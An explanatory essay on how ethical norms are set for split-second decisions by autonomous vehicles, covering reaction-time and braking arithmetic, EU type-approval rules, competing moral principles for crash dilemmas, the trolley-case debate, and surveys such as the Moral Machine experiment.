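# How Norms Are Set for Ethical Choices That Autonomous Systems Make in Seconds

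## What an autonomous system decides in the last seconds before harm

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, some military drones, and hospital software that allots beds or ventilators without waiting for a doctor. Nearly everything these systems do is morally routine. But now and then one has only a second or two to act, every available action endangers somebody, and informed people arguing in good faith disagree about which action is right. Because there is no time to ask anyone, people have to fix the system's behaviour beforehand. If that behaviour is to rest on more than the preference of a single company, they need a norm, which is a shared rule or standard that requires, permits or forbids it.

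Most of the evidence on how people set such norms comes from autonomous road vehicles, because they already operate among the public. By the end of 2025, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had driven well over 100 million miles with no human at the wheel, according to its paper *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

### From sensor to brake

In a driverless car, an automated driving system (ADS) replaces the driver. The ADS is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within stated conditions, such as one city in fair weather. It runs in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software works out what is there and where each thing will probably go next, other software plans a path, and the computer sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor.

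In Waymo's cars, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by bouncing laser light off things) feed a neural network that merges their signals into a picture of the objects around the car. Another network uses that picture to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer checks those trajectories.

The car keeps moving during all this. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the distance it travels before a command takes effect as v × L metres, where v is the speed in metres per second and L is the delay in seconds. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, the car travels 2.8 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds.

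Engineers therefore measure response times in milliseconds. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) reports that a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h in town must have its control signal ready in under 90 milliseconds. The research system in *Beyond Planning* (2026) runs its loop 20 times a second, which allows 50 milliseconds per pass, and perception alone uses about 16 of those. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports a slower time of 277 milliseconds from end to end in one autonomous racing car.

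The penalty for delay is steep. The experimenters behind *SWIFT* (2026) held back each of a driving system's commands by a fixed interval, and put the system through 660 simulated runs at each length of delay. With no added delay the system succeeded in 372 runs, with 100 milliseconds in 344, with half a second in 110, and with a full second in 6. (The longer delays also meant fewer decisions per second, so the test combines two handicaps.)

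So little time rules out, for now, AI that reasons step by step before it acts. The driving model in *FactorDrive* (2026) reasons this way, and it took a median of 3.42 seconds per decision on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. A car at 50 km/h covers 47 metres in that time. Faster hardware and more efficient software will shorten the delay, but it needs to shrink a great deal. Waymo addresses the problem by running two networks side by side. A slower one, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets strange scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear, while a faster one handles sudden hazards. Waymo (2026) still described this division in August. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, says "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, an object appears from behind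 a parked car.

European law once drew a similar line by time scale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, defined operational functions as those delivered over milliseconds, such as braking for an emerging hazard, and tactical functions as those delivered over seconds, such as choosing a lane or overtaking. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) rewrote both definitions and dropped the time scales, though it kept the distinction between controlling the car's motion and planning its manoeuvres. It did not change the definition of time to collision, which is the number of seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or path. For a car heading towards someone crossing the road, that is distance divided by speed.

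### Twenty metres, then twelve

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps into its lane 20 metres ahead. At that speed, it would reach the pedestrian in 20 ÷ 13.9, or 1.44 seconds. If the car needs 0.2 seconds to get from sensing to braking, it travels 2.8 metres before it starts to slow. If it then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it travels another 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 12 metres. It stops after about 15 metres, 5 metres short of the pedestrian.

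If the pedestrian is instead 12 metres ahead, the time to collision is 0.86 seconds. The car travels 2.8 metres during the delay, which leaves 9.2 metres for braking. It hits the pedestrian at √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 9.2) m/s, or about 24 km/h.

A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels nearly 21 metres before touching the brake, and strikes the pedestrian at full speed in either case. The European Commission assumes this reaction time for other traffic when a driverless car turns across its path. The assumption is cautious, since *(hu)Man vs. Machine* cites research in which drivers typically reacted in 0.6 to 0.7 seconds. The Robot Report explains that Waymo's model of a good driver does not use a single reaction time, because people respond differently as a situation develops. The table adds a quick driver and a slower car for comparison.

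| | Pedestrian 20 m ahead | Pedestrian 12 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ADS at 50 km/h, 0.2 s delay | stops after about 15 m | hits at about 24 km/h |
| Driver at 50 km/h, 0.65 s reaction | hits at about 15 km/h | hits at about 43 km/h |
| Driver at 50 km/h, 1.5 s reaction | hits at 50 km/h | hits at 50 km/h |
| ADS at 40 km/h, 0.2 s delay | stops after about 10 m | stops after about 10 m |

These calculations optimistically assume that the car or driver notices the pedestrian at once and that the brakes reach full force immediately. The European Commission instead allows an automated car 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s². On those figures, the car at 50 km/h needs about 19.5 metres to stop, so it stops about half a metre short of the pedestrian at 20 metres.

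The most important row of the table is the bottom one, where a car doing 40 km/h instead of 50 stops short of the pedestrian at 12 metres. The software therefore settled much of the outcome several seconds before anyone stepped out, when it picked a speed for a street where people might step out. At 50 km/h braking alone is no longer enough, and the software also has to decide whether to steer, and towards whom. Its loop runs 20 times a second, so the car recalculates about twenty times before the impact, but it can't revise its priorities in any of those passes.

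### A reflex and a plan

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler considered a human version of this problem. He imagined a driver whose car can no longer stop in time but can still steer. People stand straight ahead, to the left and to the right, and none of them can get away. Kohler thought a court should certainly not punish the driver for steering into one person when someone else would have died had the car gone straight on. The case resembles the trolley cases that philosophers took up half a century later, but Kohler was asking whether, after the event, the emergency shielded one particular person from punishment.

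The people who decide what a driverless car will do in a crash make that choice long before any emergency, with time to argue and run tests. In *Der Weichensteller 4.0* (2019), Wörner concludes that under German criminal law, programmers who wrongly weigh one person's safety against another's cannot plead necessity as an excuse, because they are under no duress while they program. Human drivers can plead it in some cases, but Wörner notes that the excuse can fail if they brought the danger on themselves, for instance by driving far too fast.

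A driver swerves once, but a fleet of cars with the same software can also repeat a response chosen in advance wherever similar circumstances recur. Whoever chooses that response does not know who will be standing where. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) traces a machine's motivation to behave ethically to its designers, users and regulators. It adds that in systems that work by explicit ethical rules, the designers have to pick an ethical theory before they build anything, and that the theory stays the same for as long as the system is in use.

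The claim that somebody picked the outcome is weaker for cars that learn to drive. Waymo trains its driving models partly in simulation, with rewards and penalties, and then distils large models into smaller ones that can run in the vehicle. Tesla abandoned its older, explicit modules, and its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI. Under either method, the developers may never have written down which way the car should swerve. They chose the training data, the rewards, the checks and the release date, and they may not know how the car will behave around some rare arrangement of people. The company can still hardly excuse the outcome as a reflex, because it decided to release the car and had time to examine its behaviour first.

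Rules written in advance can also fail in a way that reflexes do not. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* presents a thought experiment in which a driverless car waits at a junction while children cross in front of it. The car detects a pickup truck about to hit it from behind, which might give its passenger whiplash. It is programmed to avoid such a collision if it can do so safely, so it turns right, out of the way. The truck then continues through the gap and kills some of the children. A driver who did the same in a panic would probably get some sympathy, but the programmers would have to explain why the car's test for a safe manoeuvre ignored the people it was shielding.

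### Dilemmas, shares of risk and exceptions

Arguments about autonomous vehicles tend not to distinguish between choices that call for different norms. Kohler's case is a dilemma, in which every available action causes comparable serious harm to someone. Dilemmas attract most of the public argument, but they must be a tiny part of what a car does.

Risk distribution, the way a manoeuvre divides the chance and severity of harm among the people affected, is far more common. It happens throughout ordinary driving, even when no crash is imminent. If a driverless shuttle bus with standing passengers brakes hard, they may fall, and if it brakes gently, it may hit whatever is in front. In its rules, the European Commission assumes that such a bus brakes at no more than 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in front of it, but at 6 m/s² when the hazard is a pedestrian or cyclist. The higher figure is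 the same as for a car full of belted passengers.

When another vehicle cuts in, the rules require an automated vehicle to avoid a collision only if the time to collision at that moment exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the closing speed divided by twice the braking rate, plus the delay before braking starts, plus half the time the brakes need to reach full force. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, it is 1.41 seconds for an ordinary car and 3.05 seconds for a bus with standing passengers. The rules thus expose standing passengers to a risk of falling to protect a pedestrian, but not to protect someone in a car. This seems sensible, since people in cars are protected by a steel body and seat belts. But it is still a moral judgement, and it is set among braking parameters, where few people would look for one.

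An exception to the ordinary rules may harm no one. Suppose an oncoming van drifts into the car's lane, and the only free space is an empty shoulder behind a solid white line. A sensible driver crosses the line. The European Commission's regulation lists a shift out of the lane among the responses to an encroaching vehicle, although it also requires an automated driving system to obey traffic rules. Few people would object to crossing the line here, but it is hard to say in advance how much danger justifies how large a breach, and who may be harmed by it. A similar difficulty arises after a crash. The car should normally stop, and the regulation has it aim for a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a halt in a safe condition. But a halted car can block an ambulance, and a car that pulls away to clear the road can injure someone lying beneath it.

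In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an early research agenda for AI safety, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) asked how an autonomous vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against almost certain and expensive damage to property. They also asked how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should involve the public, and whether national standards should govern such trade-offs. The agenda grew out of a 2015 conference, and more than 8,000 people signed the open letter based on it.

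Russell and colleagues' question is less dramatic than Kohler's but harder to avoid. A rule that no amount of property can outweigh even a slight risk to a person would forbid all driving, so someone has to choose a rate of exchange between the two. They also took up a practical worry from the machine ethicists Wallach and Allen, that a moral standard may need too much computation to guide a machine in a critical moment. Designers would then have to use an approximation that needs less computation, and Russell and colleagues expected that writing one for a self-driving car in an emergency would take both ethicists and computer scientists.

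## Why informed people disagree about the right choice

Someone has to choose a moral standard before engineers can approximate it. Philosophers and carmakers have defended at least six that could govern a car in an emergency, and one hypothetical case is enough to show that they conflict.

A pedestrian steps into the road in front of a driverless car. If the car brakes in a straight line, the pedestrian has a 50% chance of serious injury. If it swerves, it misses the pedestrian but cuts across three cyclists riding lawfully alongside, each of whom has a 20% chance of serious injury. The passenger is safe either way, and for the moment everyone accepts these figures.

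### Six principles and one swerve

Someone who wants to minimise total expected harm adds up the risks. Braking leads to an expected 0.5 serious injuries and swerving to 0.6, so the car should brake. Perhaps the best argument for counting this way goes back to the economist John Harsanyi in the 1950s. Suppose you had to choose the rule knowing only that you were equally likely to be any of the four people. If the car brakes, your chance of serious injury is a quarter of 0.5, or 12.5%. If it swerves, your chance is three quarters of 0.2, or 15%. Anyone who only wants to avoid serious injury would choose braking.

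Adding up harm seems to justify too much. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, which would kill one person but deflect the skid and save the crowd. If only harm counts, the car must accelerate. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake instead, and most readers will probably agree.

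The British philosopher Philippa Foot made a similar point in 1967 with two cases. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where five people are working, or steer onto a track where there is only one. A surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think the driver may steer onto the other track but the surgeon may not operate, though the numbers are the same. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will kill somebody on either track, so he should kill fewer. The surgeon has to choose between killing one person and failing to save five, so the stronger duty rules out the operation.

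The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson complicated the tram problem in a series of papers beginning in 1976. A bystander who could throw a switch to divert the tram from five people toward one would not kill anybody by doing nothing, yet most people think the bystander may throw it. They also think nobody may push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the tram. Thomson first suggested that we may do something to a threat, such as diverting it, but not to a person. In 2008 she changed her mind about the bystander, arguing that someone who would not give up their own life for the five may not make a stranger do so.

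Her later view supports a strict duty not to redirect harm onto people who were not in danger. The cyclists were safe until the car turned, so the car should brake. It should brake even if each cyclist's risk falls to 0.1 and swerving would cause less total expected harm (0.3 against 0.5). Foot is an awkward source for this result, though people often credit her with it. She let her tram driver steer towards the smaller number of people, and a car about to hit a pedestrian resembles that driver more than her surgeon because it does harm whichever way it goes.

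Leben's *Ethics for Robots* defends a third principle, minimising the greatest risk that any one person bears. The car estimates everybody's chance of survival under each action and takes the action where the lowest chance is highest. In a tie, it compares the next lowest. If we apply the same test to serious injury, the worst-off person faces a 0.5 risk if the car brakes and 0.2 if it swerves, so it swerves. Leben takes the idea from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would accept from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst position, but Harsanyi had used much the same device to reach the opposite rule.

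Leben's car swerves even if doing so gives each of ten cyclists a 0.49 chance of serious injury. The swerve avoids half an expected injury but causes almost five. Keeling adds that the algorithm needs information no car is likely to have, since the car may not even be able to detect exactly how many people are in the collision.

The argument from the veil also has a problem. Someone who cares only about avoiding injury, and is equally likely to be any of the four people, prefers a 12.5% chance of injury to a 15% chance, however cautious they are. Leben's rule gives a different answer because it treats each person's chance of survival as the good to be distributed, and it isn't obvious that a chance is good in itself, as survival is. Philosophers still argue about how much caution the veil should produce. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2025) examines Lara Buchak's proposal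 to use people's attitudes to risk in their own lives to decide how much priority society should give to the worse off.

The American philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the number of people who can be saved should not count in deciding whom to save. If one patient needs a whole dose of a scarce drug and five others need a fifth of it each, Taurek would toss a coin, because each of the six has as much to lose as any other. Critics such as Derek Parfit reply that if each person counts equally, more people must count for more.

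In the road case, a coin toss gives the pedestrian a 0.25 chance of serious injury and each cyclist a 0.1 chance. Everyone has the same chance that the car will steer clear of them, but their risks differ. To equalise the risks, the car must brake two times in seven, which gives each of the four a risk of about 0.14. That is lower than the 0.2 each cyclist bears if the car always swerves. So anyone who wants to limit the highest individual risk has a reason to prefer the lottery too, provided they think a fair draw still matters after a person has lost it.

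The philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm think the choice should also depend on how the pedestrian came to be in the road, according to Nyholm (2023) in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. If one person's recklessness created the danger, it seems fair for that person to bear more of the risk than people who took proper care. On that view, the car should brake, because the cyclists had every right to be where they were.

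In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) distinguish people involved in a dangerous situation from people who are not. Someone drinking coffee outside a café seems to have a stronger claim to safety than a driver in traffic. But cyclists could fall into either group, since they chose to ride on the road but had nothing to do with the emergency. Fault is also hard to judge from sensor data, which may show that someone stepped out but not whether they were careless or avoiding a hole in the pavement. Whoever sends a heavy vehicle down the street owes some care even to a careless pedestrian.

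The last principle is to protect the passenger. In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said the company's driverless cars would do this. Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), a philosophy blog, calls the idea a "Randian algorithm", after the novelist Ayn Rand, but it can be defended on grounds other than selfishness. A company may owe its customers special care, much as a doctor does a patient. Its car also has better information about the passenger than about anyone outside, so it can protect the passenger more reliably. And if people refuse to ride in cars that might sacrifice them, they may stay in more dangerous ones. The objection is that people outside the car did not buy it or agree to the principle.

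| Principle | Each cyclist's risk is 0.2 | Each cyclist's risk is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | brake (0.5 against 0.6) | swerve (0.5 against 0.3) |
| No redirected harm | brake | brake |
| Smallest greatest individual risk | swerve (0.5 against 0.2) | swerve (0.5 against 0.1) |
| Equal chances | draw lots | draw lots |
| Right of way | brake | brake |
| Passenger first | either | either |

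### Values, facts, descriptions and consent

Everyone in this argument accepts the same figures but they disagree about values, so better sensors would not settle it. They disagree about whether small risks to several people can outweigh a large risk to one, and about whether it matters who was safe beforehand.

In a real emergency, the figures would also be in dispute. If each cyclist's true risk is 0.16 instead of 0.2, the total for swerving drops to 0.48, and a car that minimises total harm should swerve after all. No car today can estimate the chance of injury that precisely. In the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the engineer Philip Koopman describes a widely used computer vision system that repeatedly failed to detect people in yellow high-visibility clothing, through long stretches of video. A car with that fault could not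 estimate the risk to a pedestrian it failed to detect.

Some of the dispute may depend on the physics of tyres. Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that, given how little the car can know, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. A tyre has limited grip, and any grip it uses for turning is unavailable for braking. If Davnall is right, people who disagree about the cyclists in theory could still agree on what to build. But the argument depends partly on the limits of what a car can know, and those limits are changing.

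People also reach different answers because they describe the options differently. "The car brakes" sounds like restraint and "the car hits a pedestrian" sounds like an attack, though both can be true of the same second. An emergency in which one person has an even chance of serious injury can also be described as part of a policy for a thousand emergencies, where the choice is between 500 injuries and 600 and no individual is mentioned. Small details can affect people's judgments more than they should. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, but accept dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch.

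People also disagree about whose consent counts. The passenger chose to ride and may have accepted the company's terms, while the pedestrian and the cyclists did neither. Harsanyi and Leben both try to address this by asking what everyone would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, but a cyclist might fairly object that hypothetical agreement is not actual consent. The same person's answer can also depend on whether they are in the car. In surveys that Nyholm describes, people wanted other people's cars to minimise harm and their own to protect them.

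Rawls thought that people in a free society would often disagree even with enough time and goodwill. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed what he called the "burdens of judgment", which are ordinary reasons why sensible people who argue in good faith still disagree. The evidence may be complicated and conflicting. People who agree on what matters can weigh it differently. Concepts have borderline cases, as "involved" does for the cyclists. Experience shapes judgement, so somebody who cycles to work may see the swerve differently from somebody who drives a van. Both sides may have weighty considerations of different kinds, with no common scale for comparing them. And no set of institutions has room for every value, so any rule has to leave something out.

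Rawls claims only that somebody can reject your answer without being stupid or selfish, not that every answer is equally good. Himmelreich (2018) concludes in *Never Mind the Trolley* that driverless cars pose mainly a political problem. Society has to find a compromise among people with different values, and a philosopher can't do that by solving a dilemma alone. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad public acceptance but argues that this isn't enough, because the public could agree on something immoral. That seems right, although it leaves open who gets to overrule the public.

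### Do trolley cases mislead?

Foot's and Thomson's examples, and the many variations on them, are known as trolley cases. Much of the argument so far has relied on them or on similar cases. Many people who work on driverless cars think such cases do more harm than good.

Koopman says these dilemmas have distracted attention from more urgent matters, such as who decides when a car is safe enough to deploy. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the same roundtable, says learner drivers are taught a better answer than any philosopher's, which is to slow down on a narrow street where something might suddenly appear. He calls the earlier moments when a driver can still avoid the dilemma "upstream decision points". According to Nyholm, the novelist Dorothy Allison reacted similarly to a puzzle about whom to save with a single lifeboat. She thought the only decent question was why there weren't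 more lifeboats.

Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, find three differences between trolley cases and real crashes. In a trolley case one person decides on the spot, while many people decide in advance how a car will behave. Teachers tell students to ignore legal and moral responsibility in trolley cases, but it is one of the first things people ask about after a real crash. Everyone knows the outcome of each choice in a trolley case, whereas a car has only probabilities to work with.

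Himmelreich doubts that a car could get into a trolley case. Suppose it must hit either a pedestrian or a wall. If it is going slowly enough to choose, the pedestrian may die but the passenger will probably only be hurt, so the harms are not equal. If it is going fast enough to kill the passenger, it may have too little control left to choose. This is a good argument about passengers and walls, but it is much weaker for the pedestrian and the cyclists, because none of them has a steel body around them and a car can seriously injure any of them at a speed where it can still steer.

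The most common complaint is that such cases almost never happen, and Himmelreich rejects it. Over enough driving, rare events become nearly certain, and the car will do something when one occurs whether or not anybody planned it. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* gives Samuel Schwartz's arithmetic. Some estimates put worldwide driving at 12 trillion miles a year, so a case that arises once in 12 billion miles would arise about 1,000 times a year. The rate is invented, and the mileage covers all vehicles. At the same rate, a fleet that had driven 100 million miles would have had a less than 1% chance of meeting such a case. The rarity objection was therefore reasonable for the early fleets, but it weakens as fleets drive more miles.

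Keeling offers a more ambitious defence of trolley cases, which doesn't depend on whether they ever happen. The ideal gas law describes gases whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law still helps physicists predict how real gases behave. Keeling argues that trolley cases similarly isolate one moral factor at a time, such as the difference between killing someone and letting them die. If a factor matters in the simple case, we need a reason to think it stops mattering in a complicated one.

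Keeling answers the point about probabilities similarly. When the outcome is uncertain, a car's software can assign each possible outcome a probability and a score for how good or bad it would be, then choose the action with the best average score, weighted by probability. Trolley cases help designers set the scores, though not the probabilities, because designers must decide what counts as bad before the software can calculate an average.

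This seems correct, but it isn't precise enough for designers. Suppose they decide that an injury the car redirects onto somebody is *k* times as bad as one it causes by going straight. With the cyclists at 0.1 each, swerving scores −0.3*k* and braking scores −0.5, so the car should brake if *k* is above about 1.7. A trolley case might persuade the designers that *k* is greater than 1, but it doesn't help them choose between 1.5, where the car swerves, and 2, where it brakes.

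The comparison with gases also has a weakness, because physicists can measure real gases to find where the law breaks down, but nobody can check an intuition about trams with an instrument. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Himmelreich quotes, worries that these intuitions respond to things with no "genuine moral significance", and Greene's trapdoor seems to be an example. After half a century, philosophers have not agreed on any principle that explains all the common reactions. Trolley cases may be safer for finding flaws in a principle, as the motorcyclist case does for harm minimisation, than for building a new one.

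The two sides of the debate over trolley cases are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Some proposals, including Leben's, feed trolley cases into an algorithm that tells the car what to do in each. Keeling considers the objections to this use decisive, because such an algorithm assumes too much knowledge and follows explicit rules, which many learning systems don't have. But Keeling still sees a role for trolley cases in discussions among engineers, philosophers and others while they design the car. Nyholm, once more sceptical, now thinks comparing trolley cases with real crashes is always useful, if only because listing the differences shows what matters in the crashes.

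Informed people still disagree about where to focus. Himmelreich would focus on ordinary driving, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view. Human drivers judge by feel how much to slow down there, but an engineer has to specify the amount or train a system that will determine it. Across a whole fleet, a small difference in caution adds up to a sizeable number of injuries.

Copying human drivers would not be neutral either, because studies have found that drivers yield differently depending on a pedestrian's race and age. The law can also add a bias that trolley cases would not reveal. American courts base damages partly on the income a victim's dependants have lost, so a company that wanted to limit its payouts would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

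Slowing down earlier, as Kuipers recommends, would prevent many dilemmas, as it did for the car doing 40 km/h instead of 50, but it doesn't end the disagreement. A car that crept past every parked van would hurt almost nobody, but it would hold up buses and ambulances. Himmelreich lists mobility, the environment and the design of cities among the things people will want to weigh against safety. They can disagree about those as reasonably as they do about the cyclists, and the answer has daily effects on everyone who uses the street.

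## What people say machines should do, and how little time changes it

Psychologists have studied public opinion on these disputes. They mostly ask about crashes and seldom about how fast to drive past a parked van, probably because a crash with two possible outcomes makes a simple question with answers that are easy to count.

### A good car for other people

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed about 1,900 Americans in six online studies. In the first study, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

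In the third study, 259 people imagined being in the car with somebody else, such as a relative. They still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative to minimise deaths was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everybody would like other people to own the self-sacrificing car. Governments often deal with such problems by making the unselfish choice compulsory, as some do with vaccination. But even when the sacrifice would save ten people, participants' average support for enforcing it by law was between 33 and 46 out of 100. In the last study, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore worry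 that a law meant to save lives in rare dilemmas could cause more deaths than it prevents by keeping people in ordinary cars.

This worry is reasonable, but it rests on what people said in 2015 about buying driverless cars, which were not yet on sale, and the researchers warned that opinion might change. It also assumes that people will own these cars, whereas someone who hires a robotaxi for a short ride may never ask how it would treat them in a crash.

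### Forty million choices

In June 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan and several others opened a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions on the site.

Visitors saw two pictures of a car whose brakes had failed. In one the car went straight on and in the other it swerved, and a different group of one to five characters died in each. Visitors clicked on the outcome they thought was better. The 20 possible characters included a baby, two doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

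Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of which was entirely random. The other twelve were two each about the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number. In each of those twelve, the software also randomised who would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

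Because the software shuffled the factors, Awad and colleagues could estimate the weight of each one by averaging over the others. They used the average marginal component effect, which for age is the probability that participants spared younger characters minus the probability that they spared older ones. It came to 0.49. Since exactly one of the two groups survives each time, participants must have saved the younger group in about 74.5% of these choices and the older group in 25.5%.

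This result would be about the same whether everyone chose the younger group three times in four, or half of the participants always chose it and the other half chose at random. It therefore doesn't measure how many people want cars to favour the young. Someone writing a norm would want to know which case is true, since in the second case half the public has no preference.

The strongest preferences were for sparing more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and humans over pets, although participants spared criminals less often than dogs. Participants also favoured people crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people and women, but less strongly. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car go straight on.

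Nearly half a million participants answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion made little difference, and none of these reversed a preference. Country made more difference. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and grouped them by how similar their answers were, which produced three clusters:

- A Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
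- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and has a much weaker preference for the young.
- A Southern cluster takes in Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It has a stronger preference for the young, for women and for the fit, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

Some of the differences between countries are correlated with their institutions. Participants from countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally, and those from countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

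The project's published country scores show only how countries compare with each other. The website rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest gets 0 and the country where it is strongest gets 1, as *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) explains. Japan's 0 for sparing the larger group means that its preference is the weakest of 117 countries, not that Japanese participants are indifferent to group size.

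The larger weakness is that the participants chose themselves, by coming across a viral website and enjoying it enough to click. The sample is so large that the standard error on the age result is only 0.0008, but its size doesn't correct for who took part. Awad and colleagues accept this and say policymakers should not treat the data as decisive. They defend the data by pointing out that the clusters broadly match cultural groupings that other researchers had already found by other means. This is some evidence that the answers aren't noise, but it doesn't show how a representative sample of any one country would have answered.

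### When equal treatment is an option

Participants in the Moral Machine had no way to say that a car should ignore people's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020) added that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States, in samples built to resemble the population, how to program cars to choose between pairs of groups. About half had to pick a group to save. Their answers were much the same as those of Moral Machine visitors, and 87.7% of them saved women over men. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so for men and women, as did about 80% for children and the elderly.

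In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the equal option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. Bigman and Gray also suggest imagining that the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. Even if the totals had revealed a racial bias, nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

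Awad and colleagues pointed out in a published reply that the first two options in the main study used the word "kill" and the third did not. Fewer people would pick the third if it were described, just as accurately, as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. The second study's blunter wording reduced support for equal treatment by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also argued that participants who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves by deciding on other grounds. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared.

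The reply also included new data from 585,531 Moral Machine users. After their session, they saw a slider for each factor, which they could set in the middle to treat both sides equally. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status, even though the same people had favoured the rich when choosing between pictures. For age, lawfulness, species and the number of lives, most people's final slider position was away from the middle.

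The two teams agree about more than their exchange suggests. When people can choose to have a car ignore sex, fitness and status, almost all of them do. The real conflict is over age, where the sliders are weaker evidence than they look. Each slider started roughly where the person's earlier choices had put it, which probably pulled the final answer the same way. Bigman and Gray's question had no such starting point, but its friendlier wording pulled answers in the other direction. I would not base a rule about children on either result.

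The difference matters because researchers now use the Moral Machine's averages as a benchmark for AI. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents each language model with 10,000 such dilemmas, calculates the weight it gives each of the nine factors, and measures the distance from the human weights. By that measure, a model that ignored social status would score worse than one that favoured the rich as much as the website's visitors did, even though those visitors set their own sliders to equality.

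### Risks, headsets and ordinary traffic

The Moral Machine also showed its visitors exactly who would die. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Nyholm and Smids had already objected to the certainty of trolley cases. In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) also attribute to them the objection that real emergencies develop continuously and don't arrive as a sudden choice between two outcomes. Visitors to the Moral Machine couldn't choose other responses, such as having the car scrape along a wall to lose speed.

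Some experiments make the outcomes uncertain. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review 29 papers, one of which reports four such experiments. In these, a car can either hit a wall, which may injure its driver, or carry on towards five pedestrians, and the experimenters varied both risks. Participants chose the wall more often when the driver's risk was low or the pedestrians' risk was high, and they traded one risk against the other fairly consistently. They also chose the wall more often after learning that other drivers had done so. People can evidently answer questions about risk, which are closer to what a car's designers need to know, but their answers depend partly on what they think others would do.

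Virtual reality lets people act instead of only giving an opinion. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) put participants at the wheel of a simulated car. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, the 189 drivers mostly saved the larger group and the young, even if that meant driving onto the pavement, and many were willing to sacrifice themselves when it would save five or more people. They seem more selfless than people asked about buying cars, but they were in no real danger. In another of the reviewed studies, with 15 participants, nobody sacrificed themselves.

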